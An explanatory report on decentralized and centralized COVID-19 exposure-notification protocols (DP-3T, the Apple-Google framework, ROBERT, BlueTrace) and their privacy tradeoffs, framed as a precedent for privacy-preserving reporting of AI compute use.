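# Decentralized COVID-19 exposure-notification apps as a precedent for privacy-preserving compute reporting

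## Contact tracing in 2020 and the question of what authorities should learn

Exposure-notification apps warn people when they have spent time near someone who later tested positive for COVID-19, without revealing who that person was or where the contact happened. Health authorities in many countries released such apps in 2020. Most used Bluetooth, a short-range radio in smartphones, to record which other phones came close. That spring, governments, academics, Apple and Google disagreed over whether a central server or the phones should determine who was at risk. Much of Europe chose matching on the phones, so health authorities there ran a public program whose individual data they could not see. Governments now face a similar choice in overseeing the use of very large amounts of computing power for AI, as they do wherever they want to oversee an activity without collecting everything about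 the people involved.

### Tracing by hand

Contact tracing means finding and warning people who were near someone infected. A World Health Organization guideline (WHO, 2024) describes it as a long-standing way to control outbreaks of diseases such as tuberculosis and Ebola. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, outlined the routine in *TechDispatch #1/2020* (2020). A health official interviews the infected person, usually by phone, takes a clinical history and asks whom the person has been with. The official sorts those contacts by risk, based mostly on how close they came and for how long. The official then calls the contacts to arrange tests for those with symptoms, set up active monitoring for the close contacts, and advise the rest to watch their own health.

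Contact tracing takes people, and in 2020 there were too few tracers. According to *Real World Feedback*, a study of tracer training in California, American health officials estimated that the country needed to double its tracing workforce from about 15 to 30 professionals per 100,000 residents, and California alone was short about 10,000. *COVID-19 Case Investigation and Contact Tracing Efforts from Health Departments*, which covers the United States in June and July 2020, links heavier workloads per staff member to slower and less complete tracing.

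*COVID-19 Case Investigation and Contact Tracing in the US, 2020* (Lash, Moonan and colleagues, 2021) covers 74,185 confirmed cases handled by 14 American health agencies between June and October. Staff interviewed 59 percent of them. Of the people interviewed, 44 percent named no contacts, so two thirds of all cases produced none. One rural agency interviewed all 40 of its cases and got contacts from every one; its tracers were trusted locals who often went door to door. A suburban agency with 8,987 cases interviewed a third of them and got contacts from 7 percent. The agencies differed in too many ways to rank them fairly, but large caseloads clearly overwhelmed the staff. Six of the seven agencies with more than 5,000 cases could not interview a majority of them or could not get contacts from a majority.

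Contact tracing also depended on patients' memories, a weakness that more staff would not have fixed. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020), which set out the academic protocol DP-3T, points out that people cannot name the strangers who sat near them on a train, and that even recalling every acquaintance they met in the past two weeks is hard. Some patients may also have withheld names. In one North Carolina county 35 percent of patients reported no contacts, and in another 48 percent did. *COVID-19 Contact Tracing in Two Counties* suggests that some wanted to spare their friends a quarantine and the loss of pay that could come with it.

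Lash and colleagues estimated that the 14 agencies missed 66 percent of the contacts they should have found. They took the average number of contacts among people who named any and applied it to every case, which assumes that people who named nobody had just as many contacts to name. The estimate also leaves out strangers, such as fellow train passengers, because it extrapolates only from contacts whom somebody could identify.

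### Why speed mattered

People with SARS, the related disease that emerged in 2002, infected almost no one before they felt ill, so contact tracers had some time. COVID-19 spread before symptoms much more often. In *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*, Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2020) studied 40 pairs of people in which one had very probably infected the other, and estimated that 37 percent of infections happened before the first person noticed symptoms. In their model of the early epidemic in China, each infected person infected two others on average, and 0.9 of those two infections came before symptoms. An epidemic shrinks once the average falls below one, so transmission before symptoms was nearly enough to sustain this one by itself. *Temporal dynamics in viral shedding and transmissibility of COVID-19* (2020) gives a similar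 share, 44 percent, from 77 pairs, with a wide margin of error (25 to 69 percent).

The virus also passed quickly from person to person. In the pairs that Ferretti and colleagues examined, half of the onward infections happened within five days of the first person's own infection. *Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Contact Tracing During a Public Health Emergency* reports that a volunteer program in New Haven, Connecticut, took a median of five days to interview a case and eight to notify a contact in April and May 2020. Among notified contacts with complete dates, 71 percent heard within six days of their exposure. But an infected contact who is notified on day six has, on average, already caused more than half of the infections they will cause.

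Ferretti and colleagues therefore proposed a phone app that would keep a temporary record of who had been near whom and send warnings as soon as a test came back positive. Their sketch routed the signals through a central server, but their argument was for speed and does not depend on where the matching happens or who sees the result.

### How two phones record that they were close

A phone can find its position by satellite to within about five meters outdoors. EDPS notes that this does not work for tracing contacts in shops or on public transport, which are among the places where tracing is most useful. Bluetooth Low Energy, a power-saving form of Bluetooth, avoids the problem because it does not measure position. Each phone periodically sends a short radio message that any phone within range can pick up.

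Suppose two strangers share a tram bench for twenty minutes, both with the app running. Each phone broadcasts an ephemeral identifier, a random-looking code that it soon replaces, and stores the codes it receives with the date and signal strength. Radio signals weaken with distance, so a strong signal lasting twenty minutes suggests that the two owners sat close together. The app doesn't record names, phone numbers or locations. If one stranger later tests positive, the stored code is enough to connect the two.

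The codes have to change because a fixed code would let someone track a phone's owner. In an example from *Contact Tracing* (Schneidewind, 2020), someone stands next to the owner once, notes the code, and leaves a receiver near the owner's home to log when he or she goes out. EDPS gives 30 minutes as an example of how often to change the code.

Bluetooth measures radio contact, not the chance of infection. Its signals pass through walls and windows that block viruses, so an app can flag two neighbors who never met. The app also misses anyone without a suitable phone. Health authorities then have to decide what counts as a contact. *Digital proximity tracing on empirical contact networks for pandemic control*, a modeling study based on measured contact patterns, found that counting only contacts longer than 15 to 20 minutes and closer than two to three meters struck the best balance between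 stopping infections and quarantining people needlessly.

### What a tracing system could reveal

An official who traces contacts by hand learns nearly everything about the case. An app can separate that information into four facts, and warning someone requires much less than all four.

- Who tested positive. The system needs some proof that the diagnosis is real, or pranksters could set off false alarms. A single-use code from the test center will do. The person who gets the warning does not need the patient's name.
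- Who met whom. Some device has to compare the records of two phones. It can do so without anybody compiling a list of the patient's contacts.
- Who is at risk. The person at risk has to find out. For the warning to work, no one else does.
- Where people were. A warning does not require this at all.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, largely agreed, concluding in *Guidelines 04/2020 on the use of location data and contact tracing tools* (2020) that the apps could work without tracking users' locations or directly identifying them. Collecting more data also did not always improve tracing. The modeling study just mentioned found that tracing the contacts of contacts, which intrudes further on privacy, was ineffective.

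Even a perfect system reveals some information to the person it warns. Somebody who met only one other person that week can guess who was ill. Schneidewind describes how a determined snoop could create the same situation on purpose by opening a new account for each encounter.

Centralized and decentralized apps differ in who can see which users were exposed. In a centralized design, a person who tests positive uploads the codes their phone received from other phones. The server can link each code to a registered user, so it identifies and alerts the people who were exposed. In a decentralized design, the person uploads the codes their own phone sent out, or the secret numbers used to generate them. Every other phone downloads these and checks them against the codes it has stored to determine whether its owner was exposed.

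Health authorities had reasons to want more than the minimum data. Records of who met whom can help epidemiologists study how a disease spreads, and locations can point to hotspots. Troncoso and colleagues deliberately left such uses out of their system, which would not find hotspots, check whether patients stayed at home, or supply data for research. A health authority would learn that someone was at risk only if that person contacted it.

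### Data minimization, purpose limitation and function creep

European law already had terms for this choice. Data minimization means collecting and keeping only the data that a stated purpose requires. Purpose limitation means setting that purpose in advance and keeping to it. For tracing apps, the EDPB wanted purposes narrow enough to rule out commercial use and law enforcement. Function creep is the use of data or infrastructure for a purpose other than its original one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, warned that a government could use a central database of contacts to see who meets with dissidents, and an employer could use one to see who talks to union organizers.

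A rule against such uses works only if people follow it, so Troncoso and colleagues also wanted a technical barrier. If the server never receives a record of who met whom, its operator cannot misuse that record, and no court can order the operator to hand it over.

Article 25 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), turns these principles into a design requirement. The article, titled "Data protection by design and by default," binds the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must put suitable technical and organizational safeguards in place both when choosing the means of processing and during the processing, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the risks to people. By default, the controller may process only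 the personal data that each specific purpose requires. That limit covers how much data the controller collects, what it does with them, how long it stores them and who can access them.

Troncoso and colleagues read Article 25 as a duty to consider whether a system could use and retain less data "while achieving the same effect." Whether it could depends on the system's purpose. If the purpose is to warn people, matching on phones achieves it and a central contact list is unnecessary. If the purpose is also to give epidemiologists a picture of the outbreak, the list begins to seem necessary. So the law alone did not settle which design to use. The EDPB called both designs viable if security was adequate, and added in a footnote that the decentralized one was generally more in line with minimization. Its annex went further than the footnote, saying that an app should have no purpose other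 than contact tracing, so that people at risk get an alert and care.

### March to September 2020

- March 31: Ferretti and colleagues publish their estimates and their proposal for an app.
- April 10: Apple and Google announce that they will help health agencies use Bluetooth against the virus, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard noted in *Use of Contact Tracing Tools in the Context of Covid-19 Outbreak*.
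- April 21: EDPB adopts its guidelines on tracing apps.
- May 20: Apple and Google release their exposure-notification functions for iPhones and Android phones.
- June 2 and 16: France releases a centralized app, StopCovid, and two weeks later Germany releases a decentralized one, the Corona-Warn-App.
- September 24: England and Wales release a decentralized app, NHS COVID-19.

### The parallel with computing power

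Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized processors, which many developers rent from compute providers such as cloud companies. A government that wants to know who is building powerful AI can therefore turn to these providers. Compute reporting is a duty to tell a government who uses large amounts of computing power, or how much they use. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty, familiar from banking, requires a company to identify a customer before or while serving them. Like a list of contacts, a provider's records can contain more than the overseer needs, such as when a customer runs its jobs and how large they are. The apps are relevant to compute rules because both raise the question of how little an overseer can learn while oversight still works. This comparison is an inference from how the apps worked, since their designers were trying to stop a virus and had no reason to consider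 data centers.

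## How decentralized apps matched contacts on the phone

In a decentralized app, every phone has to recognize codes from an infected stranger's phone without revealing who that person is. Troncoso and colleagues published three designs for doing this in DP-3T between April 3 and May 25, 2020: low-cost, unlinkable and hybrid. They differ in how often a phone generates a new random secret, which determines how much data a patient has to publish and how much strangers can learn from it.

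### One infection under the low-cost design

Call the two strangers on the tram Lena and Jonas. They share the bench on a Monday, and on Friday Lena tests positive.

When Lena installs the app, her phone picks a random seed. At the start of each day it replaces the seed with a hash of the old one:

SKₜ = H(SKₜ₋₁)

Here SKₜ is the seed for day t, and H is a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Someone who knows Monday's seed can therefore compute Tuesday's and every later one, but not Sunday's.

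The phone then turns the day's seed into a batch of ephemeral identifiers:

EphID₁ ‖ EphID₂ ‖ … ‖ EphIDₙ = PRG(PRF(SKₜ, "broadcast key"))

The inner function, PRF, combines the seed with a fixed public phrase to make a working key. The outer function, PRG, stretches that key into a long string of random-looking bytes, which the phone cuts into 16-byte identifiers. A phone that changes its identifier every L minutes needs 1,440/L of them a day, or 96 if L is 15. Without the seed, an observer cannot tell that any two of the 96 came from the same phone. The phone also broadcasts them in random order, so someone who later learns the seed cannot tell from it what time of day each identifier was used.

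During the twenty-minute ride, Jonas's phone receives two or three of Lena's identifiers. It stores the date with each one, and keeps a more exact time only until it has processed the next download from the server. Both phones delete their records after 14 days, or after whatever period the health authority recommends. Even recording encounters with 100 people every 15 minutes for two weeks would take only about 5 MB of storage. So far, the server has no data about Lena or Jonas.

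Lena's symptoms begin on Wednesday, and she tests positive on Friday. The health authority then authorizes her to upload, and either the authority or Lena sets the day she probably became contagious, one to three days before her symptoms began, in this case Monday. Her phone sends the server the date and Monday's seed, from which anyone can compute the seeds for the rest of the week. The phone then deletes the old seed and starts again from a new random one, so that strangers can't use the published seed to recognize her identifiers from then on.

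The server now holds a 32-byte number and a date, but no name and no record of anyone Lena met. Troncoso and colleagues relied on the server to stay online and pass on every entry without adding or removing any, but not to protect anyone's privacy. Troncoso, Bogdanov and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Decentralized, Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, a retrospective by much of the same team, report that legal experts still classified the seeds as pseudonymous personal data under the GDPR. This slowed the exchange of seeds between European countries.

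Jonas's phone, like every other phone with the app, regularly downloads the new seeds. It uses Lena's seed to regenerate 96 identifiers for each day from Monday to Friday, 480 in all, and searches its own records for them. A match counts only if the phone received the identifier on the right day and before the server published the seed. The second condition stops pranksters from causing false alarms by broadcasting identifiers generated from a published seed. The phone finds the identifiers it received on the tram, combines their signal strength and duration into an exposure score, and warns Jonas if the score exceeds a threshold set by the health authority.

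The server sends the same file to everyone, so its operator cannot tell that Jonas's phone found a match. After 14 days the server deletes Lena's seed.

### Hiding which identifiers belong together

Publishing a single seed takes little data because it covers a whole week of broadcasts, but for the same reason it reveals a lot. Suppose someone recorded Lena's identifiers at a tram stop on Monday and outside a clinic on Thursday. Once her seed is public, that person can tell that both came from one phone. Lena also cannot report the tram ride and hide Tuesday evening, because anyone can use Monday's seed to derive her identifiers for every later day.

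The unlinkable design, which Troncoso and colleagues added on April 7, has no chain of seeds. The phone draws a new random 32-byte seed for every 15-minute period, numbered i, and broadcasts part of its hash:

EphIDᵢ = the first 128 bits of H(seedᵢ)

A phone that receives this identifier stores H(EphIDᵢ ‖ i), a hash of the identifier and the period number, instead of the identifier itself. If an attacker records an identifier and rebroadcasts it in a later period, the resulting hash is different and matches nothing.

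After a positive test, the patient chooses which periods to report and might leave out, for example, Monday morning and Friday night. Troncoso and colleagues thought this would help people in close-knit communities who would rather tell their neighbors in person. The phone then uploads the seeds for the remaining periods. Requiring seeds instead of identifiers prevents people from claiming someone else's identifiers as their own, because an eavesdropper can pick up an identifier but cannot compute its seed.

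The server computes the same hashes that nearby phones stored and puts them into a Cuckoo filter, a compact table that can show whether it contains a given item without listing its contents. The server publishes a new filter about every two hours, and Jonas's phone checks its stored hashes against it. To save space, the filter keeps only a short fingerprint of each hash, so it occasionally appears to contain an item that nobody added. Troncoso and colleagues chose its size so that a million users would see one such false match in five years.

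The person who recorded Lena at the tram stop and the clinic can still discover that an infected person passed each place, but can no longer tell that it was the same person. Someone who was never near Lena cannot extract her identifiers from the filter, because there are far too many possible inputs to guess. A dishonest server operator could still work out that Lena's seeds belong together, because they arrive from one phone at about the same time.

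The hybrid design, which appeared in the version of May 25, is a compromise. The phone draws a new 16-byte seed for each window of a few hours (Troncoso and colleagues recommended two or four) and derives the identifiers within that window much as the low-cost design does for a day. A stranger could link Lena's identifiers within one window but not connect her morning to her evening. Patients can withhold windows, and the phone automatically skips those in which it recorded nobody close enough to matter. This saves data, but a missing window gives the server a small clue that the patient was alone or asleep, or wanted to hide something.

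### What the extra privacy costs

Every phone has to download data about every patient, so even a few hundred bytes per patient become a large download when there are many patients. In their estimates, Troncoso and colleagues assumed that patients are contagious for five days and that phones change identifiers every 15 minutes.

For each patient, the low-cost design needs one seed and a date, which take an estimated 36 bytes. The hybrid design uses 16-byte seeds and needs 30 of them with four-hour windows (480 bytes) or 60 with two-hour windows (960 bytes). If patients leave out eight hours a day, these totals fall to 320 and 640 bytes. The unlinkable design needs 480 hashes, which a well-tuned Cuckoo filter can store in 2,880 bytes, or six bytes each.

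| Design | Bytes per patient | Daily download in Germany, 6,294 new cases | Daily download in Germany, 933 new cases | How long strangers can link a patient's identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost | 36 | 0.19 MB | 0.03 MB | From the first contagious day to the upload |
| Hybrid, four-hour windows | 480 | 2.88 MB | 0.43 MB | Up to four hours |
| Unlinkable | 2,880 | 17.29 MB | 2.56 MB | One identifier only, about 15 minutes |

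The larger case count was Germany's peak up to that point, and the smaller was its highest daily count from May 13 to 20.

The 0.19 MB figure is inconsistent with the others. Multiplying 6,294 by 2,880 bytes gives 17.29 MB if a megabyte is 1,048,576 bytes, and the hybrid figure works out the same way. But 6,294 times 36 bytes is 0.22 MB. The table's figure matches 32 bytes per patient, the size of the seed alone, so the table evidently leaves out the date. (Elsewhere the same paper gives the date as two bytes, which would make 34 bytes per patient.) Using 32 bytes instead of 36 lowers the total by about 25 kilobytes per phone per day, too little to affect the comparison.

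The estimates assume that every confirmed patient uploads, so in that respect they are upper limits. But Troncoso and colleagues expected large EU countries to stay below about 2,000 new cases a day, because governments would tighten restrictions if infections rose. The unlinkable design needs 5.5 MB per phone per day at that level, and would need 55 MB at 20,000 cases.

The unlinkable design also requires servers to send far more data. At Germany's spring peak, with ten million users, they would have sent about 180 terabytes a day, compared with two under the low-cost design. Since every phone fetches the same file, a content delivery network, which keeps copies on servers in many places, can handle much of this traffic. Even so, the developers of most decentralized systems kept downloads small and accepted that strangers could link some of a patient's identifiers, as Troncoso and colleagues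 acknowledged in 2022.

### The Apple–Google key schedule

Most European apps ran on the Apple–Google framework, so the two companies decided how users' phones generated identifiers. Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) sets out the procedure.

1. Each day the phone draws 16 random bytes, the Temporary Exposure Key. This plays the part of DP-3T's seed, but one day's key has no connection to the next.
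2. From the daily key the phone derives a second key, the Rolling Proximity Identifier Key, using HKDF, a standard method for making one key from another.
3. The phone divides time into ten-minute intervals, 144 to a day, and numbers them. It encrypts the number of the current interval with the identifier key, using the standard cipher AES. The 16-byte result is the identifier it broadcasts.

In symbols, for day i and interval j:

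RPIKᵢ = HKDF(TEKᵢ, "EN-RPIK")

RPIᵢ,ⱼ = AES(RPIKᵢ, "EN-RPI" ‖ padding ‖ interval number j)

Each interval has its own identifier, but a phone does not broadcast all 144. It computes a new one whenever it changes its Bluetooth address, the number that identifies it to nearby devices. This happens about every 15 minutes, according to Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification*. The identifier and address must change together, because an observer could use an unchanged address to link the old identifier to the new one.

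The phone adds a few bytes of encrypted data to each broadcast, including its transmission strength, which helps the receiving phone estimate distance. Other phones can decrypt the data only if the owner later tests positive and publishes the daily key.

A person who tests positive uploads the daily keys for the days when they could have infected others, for example the last 14 days. Every other phone downloads the keys, regenerates the 144 identifiers from each one, and compares them with its own records. It accepts a match if it received the identifier within two hours of the expected time.

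Troncoso and colleagues point out that Apple and Google's design is DP-3T's hybrid design with day-long windows. They add that windows this long reduce the hybrid's advantages over the low-cost design. The DP-3T project also described Apple and Google's proposal as very similar to its early low-cost design. The two were more alike before April 23, when the companies revised their proposal to use random daily keys instead of derived ones.

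After the switch, strangers could link a patient's identifiers within one day but could not use the published keys alone to link them across days. The switch also limited the damage from theft. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020), an independent review of several protocols, warned that DP-3T's chain of hashes made identifiers linkable if an attacker obtained a user's secret. A thief who copied Monday's seed from a phone could also compute the seeds for the following days, whereas a stolen Apple–Google key covers one day. Five daily keys take up 80 bytes, which by the arithmetic above would have come to about 0.5 MB per phone at Germany's spring peak.

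Keeping a patient's keys from different days unlinked depends partly on the server, which receives them together. Google requires operators to discard any information about the upload once the keys are on the public list, but an operator who ignored this rule could tell which keys belonged to the same patient.

Each identifier in the Apple–Google framework contains its interval number in encrypted form, so anyone with the published key can calculate when the phone was due to broadcast it. DP-3T's low-cost design would have hidden this by broadcasting identifiers in random order. However, the known timing lets the framework reject identifiers that someone rebroadcasts more than two hours late, while the low-cost design accepts them for the rest of the day.

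The DP-3T team urged Apple and Google to adopt the later improvements in its white paper. With four-hour windows, the companies' framework would have used 480 bytes per patient. In 2022, Troncoso and colleagues still described the framework as creating one new key a day.

### What patients could still reveal

Troncoso and colleagues analyzed their designs against several adversaries: a curious user who only looks at the screen, a hacker with antennas and a modified app, an eavesdropper on the network, the health authority, the people who run the server and write the app, and a state that can subpoena any of them. They assumed that the developers would not put tracking code into the app, because outsiders would notice. If the developers did, keeping data on the phone would not protect users, because the app could send it elsewhere.

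Under any design, a warning has to let Jonas know that someone near him tested positive, and his screen shows little more than that. But a decentralized app does the matching on his own phone, using a public list, so a skilled user can learn more. With a modified app that logs the exact time it receives each identifier, Jonas could learn that the infected person was near him at 8:10 on Monday and try to remember who was sitting there. With a centralized app, he would have to open a new account for each encounter to find this out.

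Linking sightings makes it easier for Jonas to work out who was infected. Suppose a published seed shows that he met the same infected person at 10:11 and 14:14. He may have been near dozens of people each time, but perhaps only one of them was there both times. The unlinkable design prevents him from combining sightings this way, and the hybrid design allows it only within a time window.

Troncoso and colleagues considered whom this would harm. Friends and relatives would probably tell Jonas about their diagnosis anyway. He could not identify most strangers without further help, such as security footage and face recognition. That leaves people whose routines overlap with his, such as a regular passenger on his bus or a supermarket cashier.

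Vaudenay (2020) was much more critical. *Analysis of DP3T*, written on April 8 about the first version of the low-cost design, concluded that "decentralization creates more privacy threats than it solves." A photographer with a good antenna could record a celebrity's identifiers from a distance and wait for them to appear on the public list. Hobbyists could write apps that note the place and a description of each person they pass, and a group could pool the results to try to identify infected people. Police, an employer or a violent husband could also force someone to unlock their phone and use its record to see how many people they had been near and for how long.

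The independent review likewise found that DP-3T protected contacts better than it protected infected users. This criticism is correct, because anyone can download the public list, which exposes patients to more potential snoops than a private list would. But to identify a patient, a snoop needs a receiver near them and a way to link the signals it picks up to a name. Troncoso and colleagues add that doing so would probably break European data protection law. They accepted scattered risks to people who upload their data in order to avoid a central record of everyone those people had met.

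Apple and Google removed some of these risks by storing received identifiers inside the operating system, where neither apps nor users can read them. Jonas cannot look through his phone's records after a warning, and neither can someone who forces him to unlock it. This does not stop a person who brings separate recording equipment. Troncoso and colleagues proposed countering that by encrypting the public list so that only a protected area of the phone's processor could read it. This would have required Apple, Google and the makers of Android phones to cooperate.

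They also proposed splitting each identifier into pieces and broadcasting them one at a time, so that a receiver would need several pieces to reconstruct it. They estimated that a phone within five meters would have a more than 99.9 percent chance of reconstructing the identifier in five minutes, while an eavesdropper with ordinary equipment 16 meters away would have a less than 1 percent chance. The method would probably have needed changes to Bluetooth chips to avoid draining batteries.

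### Following a patient from place to place

A fixed receiver can pick up identifiers from between 20 and 100 meters away, depending on the phone and the surroundings. Someone who controls several receivers can compare their recordings with the published keys and reconstruct part of a patient's movements.

*Mind the GAP* (2020) describes a field test of this kind of tracking against the Apple–Google design. The researchers placed Bluetooth receivers at selected locations and had two testers travel along different routes. Because only government health institutions could use the real framework, the testers carried a simulator that generated identifiers according to the published specification. The researchers then treated both testers as infected, derived their identifiers from their daily keys, and recovered a movement profile for each. The experiment shows that the method works, but with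 only two testers and hand-picked locations, it does not show what covering a city would cost. A shop chain or an airport that already has equipment throughout its buildings could track people more easily than a private individual could.

The attack works only on people who have uploaded their keys, and only for the days those keys cover. Everyone else's keys stay on their phones, so their identifiers still look like unrelated numbers.

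Bluetooth can expose a phone's owner even when the app's identifiers do not. In a quick scan of an apartment building, Vaudenay could explicitly identify about 10 percent of the devices, since some broadcast names such as "iPhone of Serge." Troncoso and colleagues reported in 2022 that many devices did not support changing Bluetooth addresses, so their owners could be tracked regardless of how the app generated its identifiers.

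### Hiding the upload itself

Encryption hides what a phone sends to the server but not the fact that it is sending something. If only patients upload, an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi can infer from a connection to the upload service that a customer has COVID-19.

Traffic records of this kind were available to outsiders. For *Corona-Warn-App* (2020), researchers used sampled records from routers connected to the data center that hosted Germany's app to follow its adoption across the country from the first day. The records covered website visits and key downloads. An upload would reveal something about a person's health, but a download does not, because every phone downloads keys.

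DP-3T's design had all phones send dummy uploads from time to time, so that no single upload would prove an infection. An observer could also check the public list after each upload to see whether it had grown. Troncoso and colleagues therefore wanted the server to publish new entries in batches at fixed times.

Convincing dummy uploads were hard to make. The developers of Immuni, Italy's app, began with how a real upload looked to an observer. A patient's phone first contacted the server to check a one-time code, then contacted it again to send the keys. Immuni made both messages the same size and sent them to the same address. Dummy messages looked identical to real ones, and only the server could read the encrypted label that marked them as fake. The server discarded the dummies and waited a random time before replying, to imitate the delay of real processing.

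Dummy messages also had to resemble real ones in number and timing, which varied because patients mistyped things, paused or gave up. In one example setting, a dummy sequence had a 95 percent chance of continuing after the first message and a much lower chance after later ones. On Android, the app could send dummies in the background on its own random schedule. On iPhones, the operating system controlled when apps ran in the background, and the timing was so regular that an observer could sometimes distinguish these sessions from a person opening the app. The developers therefore sent iPhone dummies only while the user had the app open.

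Germany's app had a similar system. Thomas Klingbeil, its solution architect, described a "playbook" that simulated realistic communication with the server to hide both the retrieval of test results and the sharing of keys.

These measures give patients plausible deniability, because they can say that an upload was a dummy. They do not make real and fake uploads indistinguishable, because developers would have needed to know how patients normally behave, and nobody knew this for a new kind of app. Sending far more dummies would have helped, but it would have used more battery and mobile data.

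Dummy uploads also do not hide patients from the server, which can distinguish real uploads from fake ones and receives the internet address each came from. DP-3T's designers recommended that the server not record those addresses. But load balancers and firewalls, which large services need to handle traffic and block attacks, can keep separate logs. Troncoso and colleagues concluded that anonymity networks such as Tor could not serve hundreds of millions of users. Most apps therefore relied on the operators not to log anything that would connect a patient's address to their identifiers.

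## How centralized apps matched contacts on a server

In a centralized app, Lena's phone uploads the codes it received on the tram, and a server matches some of them to Jonas. France's StopCovid app, later renamed TousAntiCovid, used a protocol of this kind called ROBERT. The French national computer science institute Inria and the German security research institute Fraunhofer AISEC published ROBERT on April 18, 2020.

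Inria and Fraunhofer designed ROBERT for PEPP-PT (Pan-European Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing), a project that hosted several protocols. According to *France's Inria and Germany's Fraunhofer detail their ROBERT contact-tracing protocol* (IPS News), PEPP-PT said seven European governments were interested in its approach. DP-3T also started under PEPP-PT, but its team left, complaining of a lack of transparency. PEPP-PT's German protocol, NTK, came out a day after ROBERT and works in much the same way. *Centralized or Decentralized?* (Vaudenay, 2020) notes that NTK also stored users' phone numbers to send them warnings.

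### One infection under ROBERT

ETSI's *Back-End mechanisms for pandemic contact tracing systems* (2021), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, sets out ROBERT's steps. When Jonas installs the app, it first has to pass a check that keeps out bots. It then registers with the server without giving his name or phone number. The server opens a record for him that contains:

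- a random 40-bit permanent identifier, which only the server knows
- two secret keys that it shares with Jonas's phone, one for encrypting messages and one for authenticating them
- a list of the time periods in which he was exposed, which starts out empty
- the time of his last status query, and whether the server has already warned him.

The server also generates the codes that Jonas's phone will broadcast, and the phone fetches them in batches. For each period i, typically about 15 minutes, the code is:

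EBIDᵢ = ENC(K, i ‖ ID)

Here ID is Jonas's permanent identifier, K is a secret key that only the server has, and ENC is a cipher. A cipher is reversible, unlike DP-3T's hash function, so anyone with K can pick up a broadcast code and decrypt it to recover the permanent identifier.

On the tram, Jonas's phone broadcasts a 16-byte message made up of the current code, an encrypted country code, the time, and a short authentication code computed with his key. Lena's phone checks that the time is within a few seconds of its own clock and stores the message.

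On Friday Lena tests positive and receives a code that authorizes her upload. Her phone sends the server the messages it received while she was contagious, with the time of each. It sends none of her own codes. The server then processes Jonas's message as follows.

1. It checks that the time in the message matches the time at which Lena's phone received it.
2. It decrypts the country code, and forwards the message if it belongs to another country's server.
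3. It decrypts the broadcast code with K, which yields the period and Jonas's permanent identifier.
4. It checks that this identifier belongs to a registered user and that the period fits the time of the encounter.
5. It uses Jonas's key to verify the authentication code, so that nobody can upload an invented message in his name.
6. It adds the period to his list of exposures and erases the message.

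Jonas finds out only when his app next queries the server, which it does regularly, sending its current code, the time and an authentication code. The server looks up his record and computes a risk score from the list of exposures and from data such as the length and signal strength of each contact. It replies with 1 if the score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the reply is 1, the app shows him instructions, for example to get tested. The reply does not include when the contact happened or who was ill. After a warning, the server rejects his queries until he can show that he is no longer at risk, perhaps with a negative test.

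### BlueTrace and the phone call

Singapore released its TraceTogether app in March 2020, before either European protocol was published. BlueTrace, the protocol behind it, also became the basis of Australia's COVIDSafe. As in ROBERT, the server issues temporary codes and can decrypt them. Each BlueTrace code is valid for 15 minutes. But BlueTrace users also give a phone number at registration, which the server stores with their permanent ID.

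When Lena's and Jonas's phones come near each other, they exchange temporary codes, phone models and signal strength, and each phone keeps the record for 21 days. If Lena tests positive, the health authority asks for her log and gives her a PIN to upload it. The server decrypts Jonas's code, finds his ID and looks up his phone number so that an official can call him. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) describes this as a blend of the centralized and decentralized models, because phones log the encounters and a public health authority analyzes them.

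During the call, an official can correct Bluetooth errors. Jonas can say that he was in the next apartment, behind a wall, or that he and Lena talked for an hour without masks. The official can also answer questions and arrange a test. ROBERT's server has no phone number for Jonas, so it has to wait for his phone to contact it. The tradeoff is that Singapore's authority learned exactly whom each reporting patient had been near, and the police later used the app's data.

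BlueTrace limited this knowledge in two ways. Each country's authority had its own decryption key and passed foreign codes to the authority that had issued them. Users could also withdraw, and the authority then deleted their record so that old logs no longer led to their phone numbers.

### What the server can reconstruct

If ROBERT's operator follows every rule, it holds little information about users. After Lena's upload, the server's database shows that a pseudonymous user was near an infected person during a particular period on Monday, but not Jonas's name or that the patient was Lena. Users who never met a reporting patient have no exposures on record.

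An operator who kept everything could do much more. Suppose Lena's upload contains messages from Jonas and two other passengers, Mia and Paul. If the messages arrive together, the operator can tell that these three pseudonymous users all met the same patient. If Mia later tests positive, her upload shows whom she met, perhaps including Lena and Paul. ETSI points out that an operator could merge such lists into a larger graph of contacts. The graph would omit meetings between two people who never reported a positive test, because every link involves at least one person who did. Vaudenay called the part that centralized systems could reveal "scary enough," but because of these gaps he considered it an exaggeration to say that they reveal "the social graph."

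Pseudonyms would protect the people in this graph only partly. ETSI warns that an attacker could identify people by matching the graph against public data, such as friendships on social networks. Internet addresses could also identify them. Jonas's phone contacts the server under his pseudonym whenever it fetches new codes or asks for his status, and each connection comes from an address that his internet provider can trace to a customer. If Lena uploads from the same address as her status queries, the operator can work out which pseudonym is the patient's.

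The server's key puts even people with no infected contacts at risk. Anyone with the key and receivers at a tram stop and a clinic can tell that the same user passed both. With BlueTrace, the authority could also look up that user's phone number. Under DP-3T, strangers can link sightings this way only for patients who have published their seeds.

*ROBERT* was meant to withstand "honest-but-curious" authorities, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the data it gives them. Against an authority that breaks the rules, users have only its promises to rely on:

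- not to record who is behind a pseudonym at registration
- to strip internet addresses and other identifying details from incoming messages
- to separate the messages in each upload and mix them with other patients', so that nobody can tell which ones arrived together
- to erase each message after processing it
- to use the key only for matching reported contacts.

Engineers can strengthen some of these promises. A mixnet, a chain of servers that shuffles messages, could hide which phone sent what, or a hospital could collect uploads and mix them. *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems* (Morio, Esiyok and colleagues, 2022) reports that nobody deployed a mixnet. Secure hardware can make the key harder to steal, and changing the key regularly would limit the damage from a leak. But Vaudenay saw no technical protection against a malicious server operator, only legal ones,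 such as supervision by privacy regulators.

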